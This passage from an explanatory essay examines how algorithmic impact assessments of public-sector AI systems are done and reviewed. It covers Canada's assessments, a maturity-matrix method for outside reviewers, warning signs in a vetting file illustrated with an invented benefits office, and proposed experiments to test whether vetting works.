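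Longer answers can be just as uninformative. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that helps officers decide which Employment Insurance cases to recalculate first. One question is how the department will keep the system confined to the needs of its clients. The answer begins with the importance of following the Treasury Board directive that requires the assessment. A reviewer could not learn from it what would stop officers from using the model for something else.

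Some people who fill in these forms don't know how to answer them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI can't systematically assess its risks to fundamental rights. The finding is based on 38 interviews across five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. That is too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the interviewees included suppliers, users and experts in fields such as asylum and social benefits. Better guidance may help. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the legal non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public bodies through an assessment in five phases.

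### Evidence that assessments change systems

There is little direct evidence that impact assessments make anyone better off. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of tools for responsible AI, including assessment forms and checklists. About two-thirds of the tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. The classroom study of assessment forms couldn't test whether the forms prevent harm to real people, because its chatbot was hypothetical.

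The federal deadline may have had an effect, because Veterans Affairs and the State Department both withdrew high-impact uses around that time. The agencies may have found faults in those systems, or may have just wanted to avoid the paperwork. A reviewer could ask for the test results from just before each withdrawal to find out.

Canada has more experience than most countries, but it hasn't settled the question either. During the third review of its directive, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked it to improve the quality of the assessments and examine whether the existing requirements worked. According to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, internal reviewers also warned that the rules covered too little of the government's AI.

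Approval before launch can also be wrong. In Amsterdam, three bodies approved the welfare model while the Participation Council objected, and nobody could tell who was right until the live pilot. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on ten years of community-led audits, argues that evaluators mostly need data on outcomes, not access to a model's internals. It says such data "does not even exist".

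### Grading both the process and its results

Kim and colleagues propose reviewing a whole project with a "maturity matrix". Each row covers one part of the work, such as considering alternatives or engaging stakeholders, and gets two grades from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). One grade is for how the team did the work and the other is for the result. Separate grades make sense because a careful team can still produce a bad system, and a careless team may produce a good one by luck.

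The reviewers come from outside the organisation and work in four steps.

1. **Find the people responsible.** They identify who leads, designs, builds, introduces and uses the system, and whom it affects.
2. **Interview them and collect the evidence.** The evidence includes data, code, models and documents.
3. **Grade each row twice.** The matrix describes what each grade means.
4. **Give an overall grade and recommend improvements.** The lowest overall grade is for organisations that don't give the reviewers enough access to do the job.

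The full matrix, on the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) website, has a row on alternatives that fits the invented office. A team gets a 1 for process if it hasn't considered how people do the job today. It gets a 3 if it has considered both that and some simple alternatives without AI, though not the alternatives in depth. The office measured its old process thoroughly but only discussed writing its own selection rules, so it would get a 3.

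The office's grade for results is harder to decide. A 2 requires some reason to believe that the AI system is better than the present process "across all key dimensions", and a 1 means there's no reason to think it better on any. The software raised fewer false alarms for most people but more for the language group, so it falls between the two grades. The reviewer would have to record the problem in a different row, which covers how a system's effects are distributed.

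In the early rows of the matrix, "results" can also mean strong reasons to expect a benefit rather than actual effects on people, so a team can get the top grade before anyone has used the system. The matrix also contains a "not" that someone presumably left in by mistake. Read literally, it gives the top grade for acting on stakeholders' views to a team that has incorporated none of them.

#### How the researchers tested it

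Kim and colleagues tried their approach on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which a private company had already abandoned, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They used lessons from the first case to design the matrix, so only the second was a fresh test of it.

The interviews did uncover problems. The company had built its tagging tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one employee described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". A staff member at the housing agency wanted to know how the model later affected people but had no way to find out.

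However, the researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, and interviewed nobody who needed housing. The trial is therefore better evidence about grading a team's process than about grading its results. The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Most thought the approach comprehensive and usable, though some expected different reviewers to judge inconsistently. One could not imagine any organization they had worked with volunteering for an outside review.

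Kim and colleagues present this as early evidence. They say a real test would follow organisations for years and compare those that use the matrix with those that don't. Until someone does that, the matrix is most useful as a list of questions, and two reviewers should grade the same file separately to see how far they agree.

### Signs of a poor vetting

A reviewer with only a day can look for five warning signs. The last column of the table shows what they would find in the invented office's file.

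| Warning sign | Document to ask for | What the invented file contains |
|---|---|---|
| No indirect stakeholders named | The list of affected groups and the drawing of the workflow | Applicants, their children and advice charities, with a reason for not testing effects on employers and landlords |
| No baseline data | Dated tallies and audit results for the old process | 1,200 false alarms and about 300 missed cases a year, where office records showed 700 and none |
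| Limits set after the results | Every dated version of the test plan, and a log of who first opened the results | A 3-point margin in a version older than the shadow test |
| No expert dissent recorded | Each panel member's estimates and the notes of the discussion | Investigators' estimates of 8 to 12 in 100 for rent arrears, and the charity adviser's 30 |
| No finding that changed anything | The record of changes to the plan, the system and the decision | The exclusion of the language group for a year |

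The dates are especially important. In the shadow test, the software failed the 3-point margin for the language group because the largest plausible rise was 4.4 points, but it would have passed a 5-point margin. If someone had changed the margin from 3 to 5 after opening the results, the final version of the plan would look fine, and only the earlier version would show the change.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, since experts sometimes agree and a good system may pass every test without needing a change. A reviewer who finds no dissent can phone two panel members and ask what they said. If nothing changed, the reviewer can check whether any test could have led to a change. None could have if the plan set no limits, or set limits that no plausible result would exceed.

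It also helps to follow one concern through the whole file. For the language group, the reviewer would start with the entry on the list of concerns, then find the measure, the limit, the raw results and the decision. They can confirm that 300 wrongful selections among 1,880 honest applicants is 16.0%, as reported, then pull 20 of those 300 applications and check that each had nothing wrong with it. A language model can write a convincing impact assessment in minutes, so a well-written file is no longer much evidence that anyone did the work. Dated logs and case records are harder to invent, and a reviewer can check them against the people they describe.

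### The paperwork objection

Many managers will say that all this produces paperwork instead of safer systems, and some evidence supports them. Staff answer eight of nine federal fields from a list, military worksheets contained answers too short to use, and a Canadian answer relies on the rule behind the question. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use reviews like theirs for show. Paperwork can also do harm if it takes up hours that staff would have spent on testing, or if an official sees a thick file and assumes that someone has dealt with the risks.

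Some of the paperwork is necessary, though. Britain's Home Office had no record of how often its English-test checks accused honest candidates, and years later neither auditors nor judges could work it out. A reviewer can separate useful records from unnecessary paperwork by asking which decision each document informed, and by comparing the hours staff spent writing with those spent gathering evidence.

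Regulators can also attach consequences to the results. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends a "substantive, rather than procedural" duty, which requires an organisation to act on what its assessment finds rather than just complete one. M-25-21 partly does this by requiring an agency to stop using a high-impact system if it can't properly reduce the risk. Article 27 on its own requires an organisation to describe the harm and plan for it, but doesn't set a level of harm at which it must not use the system.

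Better rules still wouldn't prove that vetting works, but a government could test it with an experiment. If 60 benefits offices were about to adopt similar software, the government could pick 30 at random for full vetting with an independent review, let the others follow their usual procedure, and compare wrongful investigations in each group of applicants a year later. Outside auditors would have to count the wrongful investigations in all 60 offices, because the vetted offices might otherwise look worse simply from having learned to find their own mistakes. With only 30 offices on each side, the experiment might miss a small benefit, but it could detect one large enough to justify thousands of hours of work.

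A cheaper experiment would test the reviewers. Someone could take a properly completed vetting file, plant five faults in it, such as a limit changed after the results came in or a baseline copied from the manual, and give it to ten reviewers without telling them what to look for. If they typically found only one of the five, managers would be right to call the review mere paperwork, and the office could spend the review money on more audits of real cases instead.
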